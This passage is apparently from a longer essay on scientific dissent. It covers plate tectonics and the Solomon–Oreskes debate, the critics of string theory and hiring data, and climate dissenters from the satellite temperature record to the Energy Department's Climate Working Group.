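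Oreskes answered Solomon in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008). Among other things, she objected to Solomon's standard that a field ought to agree only when one theory has all the empirical successes. Arguably, she wrote, no theory in history has met that standard, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. Wesloh's seminar slides, *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, give examples of what plate tectonics left unexplained in the 1960s, including questions about the Earth's internal structure and strength and some persistent features of the continents. Jeffreys and Beloussov were still objecting in roughly these areas. Wesloh notes that in 1994 Solomon had asked only for greater empirical success, a standard a real theory could meet. But in 2001 Solomon wrote that consensus is appropriate only in the extreme case where one theory has all the successes, and Oreskes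 is right about that wording.

Oreskes also objects that Solomon praises dissent without considering how people have used it politically, to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer and on human-caused warming. The history of drift offers little guidance on this, since no industry stood to lose money if the theory was right. But Krill rightly takes that history to show that opposing a consensus is not the same as opposing science. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes complaining that critics of climate science like to imagine a lone genius, when more than two dozen scientists did the key work on plate tectonics.

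Solomon replied that she had never meant to defend every kind of dissent. She wrote that dissent is scientifically productive when it develops empirical successes that other theories lack. Tobacco companies' objections fail that test, and so does the expanding Earth theory after about 1970. But a committee deciding whom to support has to judge before the successes arrive. In 1956, for example, it would have found Carey arguing for both moving continents and an expanding Earth in the same lecture. Wesloh asks how anyone could recognize productive dissent except in hindsight. Rolin and Wray similarly doubt that science policymakers can identify the influences Solomon wants them to balance under her wider scheme.

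## Did string theory's critics leave, build alternatives or argue from inside?

Physics has two very successful theories that don't fit together. Quantum mechanics describes particles and most of the forces between them, while general relativity describes gravity as the bending of space and time. String theory tries to combine them. Different vibrations of its tiny strings would look like different particles, and one vibration has the properties physicists expect of a particle that carries gravity. Theorists therefore hoped a single set of equations could cover all the known particles and forces.

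String theorists began as dissenters themselves. Lindley recalls in *Strung Out* that until the mid-1980s only a few mavericks worked on the subject, and they struggled to find academic posts. In 1984 two of them, Michael Green and John Schwarz, removed a serious inconsistency from the mathematics, and many other theorists took up the subject. By 2006, when Peter Woit and Lee Smolin each published a book attacking the theory, Lindley thought it hard to get a job in a powerful theory department without working on string theory.

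### Why no experiment has settled it

Strings, if they exist, are far smaller than a proton, and no accelerator comes near the energy needed to see one, so physicists have to look for indirect traces. The equations require ten dimensions, so six of them must be curled up too tightly for anyone to notice. How they curl up determines which particles and forces exist. There seem to be more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to do it, each giving a different version of the theory, and an experiment that refutes one version does not refute the rest. Smolin (2005) complained in *Why No 'New Einstein'?* that the well-studied versions disagree with experiment and that theorists know little about the versions that might agree.

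The best hope of finding a trace of string theory was supersymmetry, which predicts a heavier partner for every known particle. Most versions of string theory that resemble the real world include it, but the Large Hadron Collider has found no partners. Woit told Gizmodo that this was the final nail in the coffin (*What Ever Happened to String Theory?*, 2025). But string theory doesn't determine how heavy the partners must be, so they may be out of the collider's reach. That defense is legitimate, but it also shows why critics find the theory so hard to test. The Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow compared string theory to medieval theology because he thought neither could be tested, as Jagannathan (2006) notes in a Physics Today review of both books.

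Cumrun Vafa of Harvard thinks the wait may soon be over. He told Gizmodo that a string-based model from 2019 now gives the best fit to surveys suggesting that dark energy, whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, weakens over time. He expects a clearer picture within five to ten years. But other theories also allow dark energy to change, and string theory could survive the failure of this model. Supporters of continental drift had a much sharper test in the polar wander paths, since fixed continents would all have produced the same path.

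### Woit's criticism from a mathematics department

Woit took a doctorate in physics at Princeton and later turned to mathematics, according to Prospect. He found a position in Columbia's mathematics department, where he started a blog and wrote *Not Even Wrong*, whose title is a physicist's insult for a claim too vague to be false. In Brian Barry's terms, he both left and protested. At least one string theorist called him a moron in his blog's comment section, but his job didn't depend on string theorists' good opinion.

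Woit and Smolin, the two best-known critics of string theory, agreed on what was wrong with it but disagreed on what should replace it. In 2006 a reader asked Woit why the attacks on string theory had led to no scientific papers. Woit replied, under his blog review of Smolin's book, *The Trouble With Physics*, that criticism doesn't produce new science by itself, except when it persuades people to drop a failed idea and look for another. He said he had his own ideas about what to do instead but had written much less about them. They concerned the mathematics behind the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. Smolin worked on quantum gravity, and Woit doubted that anyone would get useful data on it.

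A young physicist persuaded by Woit would still have needed a topic that led to a job. In a 2012 discussion under his post *Latest from the Rumor Mill*, Woit asked what chance of a job offer a theorist would have after spending several years on a hard unsolved problem within the Standard Model and making modest progress. He plainly thought the chance was poor.

Woit's blog did help people check facts, and one exchange there shows productive dissent on a very small scale. He published figures on who was getting hired, and in the comments under his *Particle Theory Job Market*, a physicist complained that the compiler of the figures had missed some jobs in 2001. The compiler replied, corrected that year's total from 19 to 20 and put a warning about accuracy at the top of his own page.

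### How ranking penalizes independent work

Smolin stayed in physics. Early in his career, a friend warned him that he was unlikely to get any of the jobs he had applied for, because nobody could compare him with other people unless he dropped his own ideas and worked on what they were working on. He says he got by because he could apply particle physicists' methods to quantum gravity and so pass for a normal particle physicist. He also worked on string theory for years and badly wanted its leaders' approval, which is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty.

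In his 2005 essay Smolin explained how hiring can put original researchers at a disadvantage even if everyone is fair. A student who joins a large research program gains powerful senior allies, while one who invents a program has none. Researchers who have to develop a new technique also write fewer papers than those who can quickly apply a familiar one, and they are cited less because few people work on the same thing. In his book he adds that most universities want letters from 10 to 15 experts before granting tenure, and a few negative ones can be enough to deny it. A physicist with an unusual topic may not find ten people who understand it.

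A commenter on Woit's 2012 post made a similar point without blaming string theory. The commenter wrote that senior theorists are mostly open to the idea that the mainstream is wrong, but that they rank people by how well they solve timely problems, and the mainstream decides which problems are timely. That seems to be the strongest part of Smolin's case, and it doesn't rely on his anecdotes about arrogance, such as string theorists greeting him at their conferences by asking what he was doing there.

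Smolin also proposed that departments hire people who hold rival views on unsolved problems, that conferences invite speakers from competing programs, and that a foundation pay for ten-year fellowships for theorists under 40 whose work fits no existing approach. A year later, in *New Einsteins need positive environment, independent spirit* (2006), he asked funders to act more like venture capitalists and back a few "valley crossers", physicists who look for new territory, alongside the skilled climbers whom the system already rewards.

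### The Perimeter Institute

In 2001 Smolin left Pennsylvania State University for the new Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, which Mike Lazaridis, a founder of the BlackBerry company, had set up with his own money. Smolin stayed in his field and helped build the institute into a home for people working independently on the foundations of physics. He claimed that other leading researchers on alternatives to string theory were also leaving the United States for better offers abroad.

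Smolin's own alternative is loop quantum gravity, which he developed with Carlo Rovelli, Abhay Ashtekar and others. It applies quantum rules to space itself, so areas and volumes come in smallest possible units, as matter comes in atoms. It needs no extra dimensions and doesn't try to unify gravity with the other forces. Loop researchers and string theorists therefore compete to explain quantum gravity, but only string theorists are also trying to explain why the known particles exist.

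The Perimeter Institute had both string theorists and critics of string theory. Two of Smolin's colleagues there, Alex Buchel and Rob Myers, did important work in string theory. Neil Turok, as director, told incoming students that nature had turned out to be simpler than the supersymmetric, string and loop models. Johnston reports in *Perimeter Institute welcome speech reignites the string wars* that Woit was delighted and that the string theorist Luboš Motl answered with a 4,000-word rebuttal.

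Physicists who shared a building could still misunderstand each other. In *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?*, the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons remembers a talk at Perimeter where string theorists wanted to learn about another approach, but the discussion got stuck on how the speakers were using the word "dimension".

### The string theorists' reply

Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist in Santa Barbara, reviewed both books for *American Scientist*. He also posted the review online as *Guest Blogger* (2006), explaining there that the magazine had chosen the title "All Strung Out?" but that he had insisted on the question mark, because physicists joke that the answer to a question in a title is always no. Smolin (2007), in *Lee Smolin's response*, said the review had treated him respectfully and stuck to the evidence, but the exchange that followed grew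 sharper.

In his second reply, *Guest Post* (2007), Polchinski wrote that the concentration on strings was "overwhelmingly" a scientific judgment, made by people with very different tastes. String theorists had also taken up good ideas from outside, such as holography, the proposal that a surface can encode everything inside it. He conceded that sociology has some effect and that younger theorists trained only in strings might find it hard to change fields. But he thought Smolin had stretched the facts to make sociology's effect look large.

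One of his examples was the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. Smolin's book said string theorists had widely expected the constant to be zero or negative, so the discovery of a positive one in 1998 caused a crisis. Polchinski answered that this never happened. He said the expectation would follow only if supersymmetry were perfect, and everybody already knew it wasn't, or its partner particles would have been found long before.

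They also argued about Juan Maldacena's proposal, made in the late 1990s, that a theory of gravity inside a certain kind of curved space is equivalent to a theory of particles, without gravity, on the boundary of that space. In 2001 Smolin and a co-author argued against the strong form of the claim. A rigorous theorem seemed to fix the paths of light inside the space, which would leave gravity no way to bend them. Polchinski replied that, if so, nothing could slow signals on the boundary either. But particles there interact, and signals do slow down in any region that contains matter, so Smolin must have inferred more from the theorem than it proved.

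Polchinski seems to have won that argument without needing an experiment. Theorists can catch some errors by working out what a claim implies and checking that against something both sides can calculate. He was less convincing on hiring, because physicists with different tastes can still make the same judgment if they trained in the same few places. The physicist Steve Hsu reported in *Survivor* (2008) that over 15 years Princeton had produced 23 of the new North American professors in particle theory and related fields, Harvard 18 and Berkeley 16, while many good departments had produced one or two. But those figures cover every kind of theory in these fields, so they can't show that string theorists in particular favored their own.

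### Physicists who changed topic

Steinn Sigurdsson worked on string models at Caltech around 1990, but the number of possible versions discouraged him, and he became an astrophysicist. Woit recounts this in *The Dynamics of Cats on Yarn Theory*, which he could do only because Sigurdsson had written about it himself.

Physicists leave the field so often that a few more departures would attract no attention. *Competition and survival in modern academia* (2025) cites research finding that about half of the physicists who began publishing in 2000 and 2010 had left the field after a decade. Hsu recalled a Berkeley professor telling students that about one in four of the department's theory graduates would get a permanent post. An observer could not tell whether someone had left because string theory seemed hopeless or because there was no job. Hirschman's day-care example has the same problem,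 but departures from physics are an even weaker signal.

Many other string theorists stayed in the same departments, often with the same title, but took up particle physics calculations, exotic materials or black holes. The 4gravitons blogger sorted the talks at Strings, the field's main annual conference, and found that most used nothing unique to string theory. An earlier post, *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016), argues that much of this research studies the mathematics of physical theories in general and doesn't depend on whether string theory is true. At the 2011 conference, Jeff Harvey put the question "Where's the strings?" on one of the first slides of his closing summary.

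These researchers changed what the field does without publicly dissenting from it. Woit takes their move to other problems as evidence that the unified theory has failed, but a string theorist could fairly answer that researchers everywhere move to problems they can solve.

### Did string theorists get most of the jobs?

Erich Poppitz, a physicist at the University of Toronto, has counted first faculty hires in theoretical particle physics in the United States and Canada. His page for prospective students, *The people in physics around me*, lists the figures for 1994 to 2017. A member of an online physics forum averaged the counts over three-year periods, first in *Causes of loss of interest in String program* and then in *Sociology of Physics*. The shares in the last column are calculated from those rounded averages.

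| Period | All hires per year | String theorists per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2014 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The averages match what others report from Poppitz's own charts. Woit's *Particle Theory Job Market 2011* gives totals of 15, 9 and 14 for 2008 to 2010, an average of just under 13. The 4gravitons blogger describes a chart in which string theorists outnumbered all other hires only in 1999 and later made up between a tenth and a quarter of hires.

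Poppitz's chart eventually showed one string theorist among 11 hires in 2011. Critics have sometimes said there were none, but that figure dates from before the hiring season had closed. Numbers this small vary a lot, and an early count for 2013, elsewhere in the same forum thread, had about four among 12.

Poppitz's source is the *Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill*, a website where physicists post what they hear about hiring. In 1999 it carried a warning that none of its information was guaranteed to be accurate. The site leaves out many jobs at teaching colleges, in mathematics departments and overseas. When Woit reported only two string hires for 2009, the string theorist Frederik Denef pointed out that three postdocs from his own group had just found faculty jobs, in Alberta, Austin and Milan.

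Poppitz also has to decide who counts as a string theorist. He sometimes splits a person between two categories and admits that "some subjectivity definitely creeps in". Counting only people who calculate with strings misses many who attend the Strings conference and call themselves string theorists. The 4gravitons blogger suspects that critics are really complaining about "string friendliness": former string theorists remain widely respected, their students have an advantage, and other physicists borrow their methods while distrusting the alternatives.

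By the narrow count, string theorists dominated hiring for a few years around 1999 but no longer did by the time Smolin's book came out. But a professor hired at 33, which Hsu gives as the typical age, can sit on hiring committees for three decades. Smolin may well have been right about who was judging young physicists in 2006, even though the new jobs were already going to physicists outside string theory.

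### Did the critics cause the decline?

The critics probably didn't start the decline in string theory's share of hires, which had already fallen from a half to a third by 2002–2004. Woit published a critical article in 2001, but the two books didn't appear until 2006. In the first part of the decline, string theory hires fell only from nine a year to eight, while hires in other areas rose from nine to 16 as professors from the university expansion of the 1960s retired.

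Interest among theorists was also fading. The forum member counted the string papers from the previous five years among the 50 papers that particle physicists cited most, and found 12 in 2001, six in 2003, two in 2005 and none in 2010. The late 1990s had brought a burst of new results, including Maldacena's, and nothing comparable followed. Just before his book appeared, Smolin was hearing young string theorists talk of a crisis and complain that they had lost their leaders.

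Tighter budgets explain only part of the later fall in string theory hires. After the 2008 recession, hires in particle theory dropped from about 23 a year to 13, but string hires fell by two-thirds while all others fell by only about a third.

The collider's failure to find supersymmetry came too late to affect hiring before 2011, when the first important results were only just arriving. Anticipation of the collider may have mattered more, as departments apparently wanted people who could interpret a discovery if one came. A commenter on Woit's 2011 post observed that nearly all the recent hires in phenomenology, the branch of theory closest to experiment, worked on what might lie beyond the Standard Model. The 4gravitons blogger sees the string hires of the late 1990s as one fad among several, followed by others such as neutrinos, gravitational waves and quantum computing.

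The books may still have made physicists in other specialties less willing to vote for a string theorist. Woit lists those physicists' lack of enthusiasm for particle theory as one reason for the shortage of jobs, but he doesn't attribute it to his book, and the counts can't separate that effect from the others. The critics didn't get what they asked for. Woit wrote in 2012 that departments were still hiring only in the few areas that everyone agreed were hot. Their favorite topics had changed, but they weren't much more willing to hire anyone working on something else.

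### What physicists think now

Two recent surveys asked physicists which theory of quantum gravity is the best candidate. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) drew replies from 85 of the 151 registered participants at a black hole conference in August 2024. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put a similar question online in the summer of 2025 to readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society, and 1,675 people took part.

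| Best candidate | Copenhagen (78 usable answers) | Big Mysteries (1,675 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 21% | 18.9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 12.7% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 17.7% |
| Other | 27% | 11.5% |
| No opinion | 24% | 28.7% |

Asymptotic safety, another rival, keeps ordinary quantum methods, on the assumption that gravity stays well behaved at very high energies. In Copenhagen it received six votes to loop quantum gravity's five, a difference too small to mean much.

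Neither group was a random sample. The conference drew specialists on black holes, while anyone interested could answer the online survey, including physicists who never work on gravity. Two of the three Copenhagen authors are affiliated with the Perimeter Institute, though a third party compiled the results. Although the two groups differed, string theory got about a fifth of the answers both times. Among people who picked a named quantum theory, its share was 16 of 31 in Copenhagen and 315 of 699 online.

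String theory is thus the most popular candidate, but most physicists don't endorse it, so a physicist who doubts it today is not dissenting from physics as a whole. Woit and Smolin dissented from a smaller group, the theorists working on unification, who had a lot of influence over jobs in that specialty. Neither survey measured opinion in 2006.

### What the rivals produced without a shared test

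Loop quantum gravity grew into a modest but durable program. The forum member's keyword searches found 121 papers on it in 2006, 248 in 2011 and 158 in 2013, compared with 1,000 to 1,200 a year on string theory and its offshoots from 2006 to 2011. Loop researchers had more influence on the study of the early universe. A search for "loop" matched about 7% of quantum cosmology papers from the late 1990s and about half of those from 2009 to 2014. Some loop researchers also found jobs in the United States, including two young members of the Marseille group who got faculty positions at Florida Atlantic University and Bard College in 2014.

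Thomas Van Riet, a string theorist in Belgium, told Gizmodo that the alternatives to string theory "cannot compete at all". He pointed to black hole entropy, which Stephen Hawking had worked out by other means. String theorists derived the same formula from their theory for some highly idealized black holes. Van Riet sees such consistency checks as a way to make progress without experiments. Loop quantum gravity researchers have their own calculation for more realistic black holes, but they have to set a free constant to match Hawking's result.

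The two sides also value different checks on a theory. Loop researchers insist that a theory of gravity should not assume a fixed background space. Polchinski thought string theory largely met this demand through Maldacena's proposal, and that the rest of the argument was about definitions. Smolin wanted rigorous proof of claims that string theorists took for granted, including that their calculations always give finite answers. Polchinski said a good physical argument is often more reliable than a proof, and that the talks by loop researchers he had recently attended were no more rigorous than anyone else's.

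Smolin hoped astronomy could test ideas about quantum gravity, and in 2005 he pointed to a gamma-ray telescope then under construction. The telescope launched in 2008, and its observations ruled out the simplest version of one proposed effect, in which the speed of light depends slightly on its energy. But loop quantum gravity doesn't clearly predict that effect, so the result damaged the theory about as little as the failure to find partner particles damaged string theory.

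Even what string theory predicted remains in dispute. In 2025 Rovelli told Gizmodo that the theory had lost support because its predictions kept failing, and he listed a negative cosmological constant among them. Polchinski had denied in 2007 that string theorists ever made that prediction.

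## What became of climate scientists who rejected the consensus estimates?

Climate scientists have far more measurements to work with than string theorists do, and these have settled one point, that people are warming the planet, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that human activity had warmed the world by about 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, which is essentially all the warming thermometers recorded. The best-known scientific dissenters accept that people contribute to the warming.

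They dispute how much, how fast and how harmful the warming is. Much of the argument concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. If *S* is the sensitivity and the concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*, the eventual warming is roughly

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

The IPCC's best estimate of *S* is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Carbon dioxide is now about one and a half times its preindustrial level, so by this formula it would eventually cause about 1.5°C of warming at the low end and 2.3°C at the high end. Estimates of harm are even less certain because they also depend on how rich people will be and how well they adapt.

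### How the IPCC handles objections

The IPCC assesses published research and does none itself. Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, and the panel's leaders choose a team of authors for each chapter. The authors write a first draft and send it to outside experts. Anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring some relevant expertise. They send a second draft to both experts and governments. Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to resist changes that the chapters don't support. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

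Each chapter also has review editors, who check that the authors have responded to every comment. *The Fix is Still In* (Dessler, 2026) explains that the authors must either revise the text or give a valid scientific reason for leaving it alone. The IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks a neutral editor is essential because people who have spent months on a draft tend to decide that hostile reviewers are idiots.

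Polanyi's republic of science had no formal process for hearing complaints, and the IPCC's review is about as close to one as any large field has come. (Some proposals for an international scientific body on AI take the IPCC as their model.) The review guarantees dissenters an answer, though it may be a one-line rejection, and the review editors belong to the same profession as the authors. It is also slow, because reports come out years apart and authors can't consider papers published after a cut-off date. But dissenters can help write the reports, as John Christy did when he was a lead author of the chapter on observed climate change in the 2001 report.

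### A satellite record that showed cooling

Christy and Roy Spencer, both now at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, found a way to measure the atmosphere's temperature from space. Oxygen gives off microwaves whose strength depends on its temperature, and American weather satellites had been measuring them since late 1978. The two men published their first results in 1990 and received a NASA medal for the work. The Department of Energy still lists the medal among Christy's honors.

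By the mid-1990s their satellite record showed the lower atmosphere cooling slightly, while thermometers on the ground showed warming. Opponents of emissions limits cited it constantly. According to theory, the lower atmosphere should warm at least as fast as the surface, so if the satellites were right, something was wrong with either the thermometers or the theory.

The error was mostly in the satellite record. The instrument looks straight down and to the sides, and the slanted views take in more of the high atmosphere. Christy and Spencer isolated the lower layers by subtracting the slanted views from the steeper ones in suitable proportions. But drag from the thin air gradually lowered the satellites' orbits, which made the slanted views less slanted. Those views then picked up more warm air from below, and subtracting them produced a false cooling trend. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel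 of Remote Sensing Systems, a small California company, worked this out in 1998.

Wentz and his colleague Carl Mears found a second problem in 2005. A satellite's orbit also drifts, so it passes over each place at a different time of day, perhaps in the cooler evening instead of the afternoon. Christy and Spencer had corrected for this, but in the tropics their correction went in the wrong direction. Within months they agreed, thanked Mears and Wentz in a letter to *Science*, and changed their numbers.

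| Change to the record | Period covered | Trend before (°C per decade) | Trend after (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling orbits, as Wentz and Schabel calculated it in 1998 | 1979–1995 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Time-of-day drift, as Christy and Spencer corrected it in 2005 | December 1978–July 2005 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Christy and Spencer's general overhaul in 2015 | December 1978–March 2015 | +0.14 | +0.11 |

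In 1998 Christy and Spencer accepted the orbital effect, which raised their warming trend, but they also removed a false warming caused by changes in the instrument's temperature, which canceled more than half of that increase. Their record now shows clear warming of about 0.16°C per decade, though less than the other main records show.

In 2006 Christy, Spencer, Mears and Wentz all helped write a US government report on the discrepancy. It concluded that satellite and thermometer records no longer differed seriously in the global average, though they still differed in the tropics. Christy has since focused on the narrower claim that climate models show the tropical atmosphere warming too fast, and the IPCC's 2021 report partly supported him on the upper layers.

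Christy and Spencer's dissent was productive even though their early trend was wrong. They had built a measurement that nobody else had, and other groups could recalculate the trend from the same raw readings. But finding the errors took years, and in the meantime politicians cited the false cooling to argue for doing nothing.

### A doubter checks the thermometers

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the temperature records from weather stations. Critics had complained that cities had grown up around the stations, that some stood next to parking lots or air conditioners, and that climate scientists used only a fraction of the available stations and adjusted the readings. Muller thought these complaints deserved a proper answer. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth started Berkeley Earth, a rival program with its own staff and donors. The donors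 included a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, who had funded a lot of opposition to climate policy.

The team collected records from about 39,000 stations, more than five times as many as the established groups used. When a record jumped suddenly, for instance because someone had moved the thermometer, the team cut it there and treated the pieces as two separate stations, so it didn't need most of the adjustments that critics distrusted. The team also compared rural stations with the whole set, and badly placed stations with well-placed ones.

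In October 2011 Muller announced that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, very close to what the established groups had found. Growing cities had almost no effect on the global average, and the badly placed stations showed much the same trend as the rest. He went further the next year, writing in the *New York Times* that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming.

Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organized volunteers to photograph badly placed weather stations, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Muller found, even if it proved him wrong. After the results came out, he objected that Muller's team had analyzed the wrong period and had announced its findings before peer review. Because he had made his promise before anyone had settled the details of the test, he could still reject the result without admitting that his original complaint was mistaken.

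Judith Curry, a climatologist at Georgia Tech, joined the Berkeley Earth team at the start but declined to put her name to the 2012 paper on the causes of warming. That paper relied heavily on how well the temperature record fit a curve based on carbon dioxide levels and volcanic eruptions. Some mainstream climate scientists agreed that people were responsible for the warming but also thought this method was too simple to show it. They had less reason to object to the temperature record itself, and Berkeley Earth's version is now one of the standard ones. Muller's doubts turned out to be wrong, but testing them gave the field a larger data set and an independent method.

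### Curry gives up tenure

In 2005, before she became a dissenter, Curry and several colleagues published a paper connecting global warming with stronger hurricanes. The turning point came in 2009, when hackers stole emails from British climate researchers, an affair known as Climategate. Official inquiries cleared the researchers of misconduct, but Curry began to argue in public that her colleagues were hiding how uncertain their conclusions were. She resigned her tenured post on January 1, 2017.

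Curry technically retired, and she had other plans, including a forecasting company that already employed seven other scientists with doctorates. But she wrote on her blog that the deeper reason was her disenchantment with universities and her field. She said researchers could get grants, journal space and good jobs only by working in directions that a politicized establishment approved. She no longer knew what to tell students, who often faced a choice of "scientific integrity versus career suicide". She was also tired of arguing with reviewers over papers that perhaps 100 people would read, when a blog could reach many more. She considered trying to change the system from inside but decided she didn't want that fight.

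Curry told Waldman (2017), in *Judith Curry retires, citing ‘craziness’ of climate science*, that people change the climate but that nobody knows by how much, because scientists understand natural variation so poorly. She thought slow swings in the oceans might explain a good part of the warming. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements, because oceans that were warming the air by releasing stored heat would be losing heat, and they have been gaining it. She conceded that the majority of climate scientists could be right, in which case she thought existing policies were "woefully inadequate".

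Curry's colleagues disagreed about what her departure meant. Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, told Waldman that the field would be stronger without her and accused her of lending academic authority to standard denialist arguments. Roger Pielke Jr., who had worked with her, thought the field was losing someone who asked hard questions. He said her treatment showed that tenure does not guarantee academic freedom. Pielke had recently moved from climate research to the governance of sports after facing heavy pressure himself. People had also complained that both he and Curry attacked their critics aggressively.

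Tenure protected Judith Curry's job. She had published 186 articles, and she wrote that Georgia Tech was better than most universities, so nothing suggests that it pushed her out. But she lost her colleagues' good opinion and, by her account, any way to help students who shared her doubts. She had recently advised one young researcher to stay out of the climate debate unless prepared to study it in depth. She guessed that a large "nerdy middle" of the field was already doing narrow research and keeping vague doubts private. If so, a survey of published opinion would overstate agreement, but she admitted that she didn't know how big the group was.

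Curry left and protested, as Woit did in physics. In her case the protest eventually brought her an invitation from a government.

### Five dissenters at the Energy Department

In 2025 the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the sixth National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires every four years. That spring Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, chose five people, whom the department called the Climate Working Group, to write a different report. They were Christy, Curry, Spencer, the Canadian economist Ross McKitrick and the physicist Steven Koonin, who had worked for both BP and the Obama administration.

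Skeptical Science's *The new DOE climate report* says that most of the names on the report could have been guessed ten years earlier, and asks why there were so few people to choose from. The short list is consistent with two explanations. The evidence may have persuaded almost everyone else, or, as Curry would argue, younger skeptics may have seen how colleagues treated people like her and stayed quiet.

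The group's 141-page report appeared on July 29, 2025. *Some Positive Things in that DOE Climate Report* (2025) describes it as a pleasant surprise that the report did not deny that people are warming the planet. The group disputed the size of the danger, arguing that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). A well-qualified minority could be useful on those questions. The group's difficulties came largely from how it worked and whom it was working for.

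On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Most federal climate regulation is based on that finding. E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* notes that the agency had "reviewed and relied upon" a draft dated May 27, two months before the public knew the group existed.

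*DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) describes comments on the draft from eight anonymous reviewers inside the Department of Energy. One called it misleading to discuss how carbon dioxide helps plants grow without mentioning the drawbacks. Another called the criticism of climate models unjustified and possibly biased. The reviewers had two working days, and the group took a day and a half to reply. No outside editor decided whether the replies were good enough. Travis Fisher, who organized the project, told the group he had a hunch that most of the comments would be rejected. According to DeSmog's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026), he also asked the group to keep the page numbers of the May draft because the EPA planned to cite it. McKitrick maintains that the group went through every comment carefully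 and revised the draft.

The authors had also used an AI tool to review the draft, and the review included a warning about "cherry-picked references" to work by McKitrick and Christy. Curry told the others this was far better than the review they would get from "real" scientists. In response to the AI review, they mainly made the tone less snide. Carbon Brief (2025) later found that almost 10% of the 350 works cited in the published report were by its own authors.

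These details come from emails that two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained by suing. They received more than 100,000 pages and published about 700 first, so the early coverage probably shows the five at their worst. Still, some messages are hard to excuse. Spencer wrote that if the group treated all studies the same, "we lose the war", because the other side would always have more publications. He also hoped the report would raise enough reasonable doubt to undermine the endangerment finding.

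Spencer told Waldman that the group had been free to reach any conclusion, and that it would be hypocritical to criticize its report as a government tool when governments use IPCC reports the same way. He is right that being used to make policy doesn't discredit a scientific assessment. But governments on opposite sides of the policy question all comment on the IPCC's drafts, and anyone can read the authors' replies. For the group's report, Wright's department chose both the authors and the reviewers, and another agency was waiting for the result.

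### What the rebuttal found

Dessler and Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, organized a reply of over 400 pages by more than 85 scientists. They published it on September 2, 2025, the last day for public comments. The scientists accused the group of quoting selectively and leaving out contrary results. Some contributors, including the economist Richard Tol, had written papers that the report cited. Spencer had thought Tol was on the group's side.

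The hurricane specialist Kerry Emanuel wrote a separate critique of the chapter on extreme weather. In his summary in RealClimate's *Archives for DOE*, he agrees with the group that hurricanes are too rare, and the records too short, to reveal most trends. But he objects that the group still spent most of the chapter looking for trends, including an increase in the number of hurricanes, which the scientific consensus doesn't predict. He also says it neglected trends that theory did predict and observers have confirmed. Hurricanes now drop more rain and intensify faster, and a larger share of them become very strong. Curry and her colleagues reported the last of these trends in 2005.

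The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, quickly reviewed the latest research in September 2025 and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

Dessler told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that challenges that ignore decades of evidence don't advance understanding and can distract scientists from better work. He later took a different view, telling DeSmog that the five were the best contrarians available, so the weakness of their report showed how strong mainstream climate science is. On that view the group was useful, because its report led to an unusually thorough check of the consensus. But the check took a great many scientists weeks of unpaid work, and most of what they wrote was already in the literature.

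### The group loses its sponsor

The department dissolved the group on September 3, 2025, the day after the rebuttal appeared and three weeks after the lawsuit began, so the five never had to answer the rebuttal officially. More than 2,300 public comments had arrived by then, and Curry (2025) described many of them as cheerleading or abuse. She told Waldman (2025), in *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work*, that the department had "dropped the ball" by failing to set the group up lawfully. She promised that the five would respond to the serious comments on their own and publish a revised report.

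On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside groups advising the government to hold public meetings and keep open records. The working group had met in secret at least 18 times. The department argued that the group had only gathered facts, but the judge found that it had given policy advice. He did not order the department to withdraw the report, and he did not rule on whether the science was right.

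Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, relying on its reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the report. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, found a footnote in which the agency explained that it had not used the report because of concerns commenters had raised. The dissenters' sponsors thus got the policy they wanted but dropped the dissenters' science once it looked like a liability in court. States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal. In a hostile account of their case, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026) complains that the two sides had still not begun to argue its merits in August.

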